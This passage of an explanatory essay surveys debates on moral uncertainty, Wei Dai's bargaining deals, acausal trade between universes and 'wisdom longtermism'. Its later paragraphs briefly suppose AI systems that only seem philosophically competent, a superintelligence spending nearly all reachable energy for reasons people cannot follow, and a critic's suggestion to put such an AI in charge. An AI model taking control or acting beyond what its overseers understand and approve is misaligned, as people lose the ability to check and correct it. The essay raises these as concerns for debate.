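This solves the puzzle but has a drawback. Every delegate preferred Dai's deal while the result was uncertain, but under the new rule they can't rely on any bet once they learn the result. Dai pointed out that without trade, an agent may choose an option that is worse than some alternative according to some of its moral views and better according to none. Allowing trade avoids this but may bring back the original puzzle.

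Bargaining also has practical difficulties. One commenter doubted that a person could keep the other half of the bargain. Someone who learned that the universe was vast might be unable to work much harder for the far future, because large sacrifices would make them less productive. Another noted that a parliament that meets separately for each decision can't make deals across time. If it settles every future choice at once, it has to allow for all the ways the agent might change their mind about ethics.

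Outer worlds complicate the deal even if it binds. Tom gave up power only where the stakes were small. If our universe runs inside one with room for 3↑↑↑3 lives, and our choices can affect the outer one, Tom can argue that he has kept his power and gained Eve's. An agent bound by the deal might then neglect our galaxies and devote itself to outer worlds. Since it can't observe whether a larger world contains ours, it may never know which half of the deal applies.

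### Votes and market prices

In the 2018 discussion, Dai imagined that our universe was equally likely to support 10^120 or 10^(10^120) operations, and that we could not influence any other universe. Dai thought that over 80 per cent of the delegates who care about using our universe's resources well would consider the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. The critic might have put the share at 50 or 60 per cent.

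Their estimates differ less than their conclusions. The critic argued that a substantial group would still care about our universe, so the groups that favour larger ones could not dominate. Larger universes also seem much harder to influence, except through trade. If they mattered only five times as much as ours, Dai's proposals would be five times as valuable, which might not matter much if the proposals had only a tiny chance of working.

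Dai didn't see where the figure of five came from, or why it wasn't 100. The two-envelopes problem may explain the difference. Suppose 80 per cent of the delegates value the larger universe 100 times as much as the smaller one, and the other 20 per cent value both equally. Averaging across delegates gives a ratio of 80.2 if the smaller universe's value is fixed, and 4.8 if the larger one's is fixed. Dai's estimate of the votes can therefore support something close to either figure.

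The critic's other argument relied on acausal trade, meaning deals between agents who have no contact with each other, which Armstrong wanted to prevent. If such trade is possible, our descendants could use resources here to satisfy agents in other universes, who would do the same for them. Even someone whose view gives no weight to our galaxies would then have a reason to secure them, because they could be traded for influence elsewhere.

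The critic compared this to choosing how many hours to work. The best choice depends on what your work sells for, even if you have little use for the product yourself. In an ideal market between universes, our resources would be worth their market price under every moral view. That price would reflect the preferences of everyone who controls resources. The critic took this as a reason not to value small universes much less than large ones.

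Dai replied that acausal trade was not much more likely to work than the other ways of influencing larger universes. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* compared all of these with creating worthwhile lives here, whereas the critic assumed from the start that trade would happen. Anyone who assumes this will see less to gain from Dai's other proposals.

*Universes can specialize* (2026) develops the market idea. Each universe should make what it is best suited to make compared with the others. Our descendants might therefore fill the galaxies with something they don't want, while agents elsewhere make what they do want. Competition would keep prices down. If Alice, in another universe, desperately wants a certain pattern made in ours, nobody here can demand much in return, because somebody else here would make it for less. A buyer with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake need not offer more than anyone else, so vast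 stakes don't automatically control the market.

The essay concedes that the market analogy isn't quite right. Agents might instead agree to pursue one compromise between all their values, in which case it might not matter what each universe is best at making. They might also agree to give each set of values more power in futures where more is at stake by its own standards. This resembles Dai's 2014 deal and raises the same doubts about whether a hypothetical agreement binds anyone.

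One reader of *Universes can specialize* objected that what other universes do is fixed whatever we choose, so giving something up here can't bring a reward. The author answered that if others can predict our decision accurately, the way we decide determines both what we do and what they predict. Another reader noted that trade also requires us to learn what distant agents value, to care what happens where they are, and to have values different from theirs. These conditions are hard to meet. An agent also can't use the price argument to dismiss influence on other universes altogether, since acausal trade is itself a way of influencing them.

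### Postponing the question

An agent may be able to act sensibly now without settling which remedy is right. The critic considered someone who splits their credence equally between a view on which infinite universes matter overwhelmingly and one on which all universes matter. On both views, the agent should probably protect the future of our own universe first, so that our descendants have resources for trade or research.

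Carlsmith calls his advice to aim for a wiser civilisation "wisdom longtermism", in contrast to "welfare longtermism", which focuses on how well future people will live. He borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's image of a train to crazy town, on which each stop is a stranger philosophical conclusion than the one before. Carlsmith thinks we needn't choose a single stop. We can study the stranger conclusions while being slow to act on them, especially if an argument seems merely clever and conflicts with common sense in a high-stakes decision. Preventing engineered pandemics is a safer choice because it is also good for people alive today.

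Dai worries that a wiser civilisation will not develop by itself. People might build AI systems that are excellent at most things but defer to humans on philosophy. Dai doubts that most people would then choose to learn and reflect enough to reach philosophical maturity. They might even corrupt their own values with the help of these systems and be unable to recover. The critic thought people could still improve their thinking first, or build a more philosophically competent AI and put it in charge.

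Some people believe we already understand enough to make good use of our own universe, or that we soon will. Dai thinks this is harder to believe about larger universes, which strengthens the case for better philosophy.

In *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Dai lists the possibility of influencing vastly larger universes among the open problems that more decision-makers ought to understand. Dai thinks the philosophical competence of AI is still neglected. A commenter replied that nobody needs to solve such an esoteric problem before creating an aligned AI, one that reliably has the aims its makers intended. This is a good reason not to demand an answer now, provided the AI leaves us able to look for one later.

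Dai would prefer to pause AI development and treats improving AI's philosophical competence as part of a second plan. There may not be enough time to improve that competence as much as needed, and making an AI seem good at philosophy is much easier than making it good at philosophy. Another participant in the discussion noted that philosophy requires precise reasoning and the ability to notice one's own confusion. Both are central to an AI's general abilities, so it may be hard to improve its philosophy without making it more capable at everything else.

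Even a wise adviser's recommendation might be hard to accept. A commenter on *Beyond Astronomical Waste* thought that most people would let a superintelligence use the energy of one unused star for philosophical calculations, but that fewer would let it use 99.99 per cent of the energy in every reachable galaxy on something that looked like senseless waste, for reasons they could not understand. A mistaken adviser might make the same recommendation, so people who had left the question to their adviser would still have to decide whether to trust the answer.

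Carlsmith also warns that caution can delay action until it is too late, and that a true conclusion may never seem intuitive. If we live in a simulation, the wiser successors may never exist. Some choices can't wait for them anyway, such as whether to run experiments that might lead the operators to end our simulation, or how much to favour short-term help over the distant future.

An agent with bounded values and a 20 per cent credence that it lives in a simulation may still be making a reasonable bet if it postpones the larger question. The bet looks worse for an agent that counts every life equally, because most of the stakes in its calculation may come from the possibility that it is simulated, and that is the case in which waiting for wiser successors is most likely to fail.
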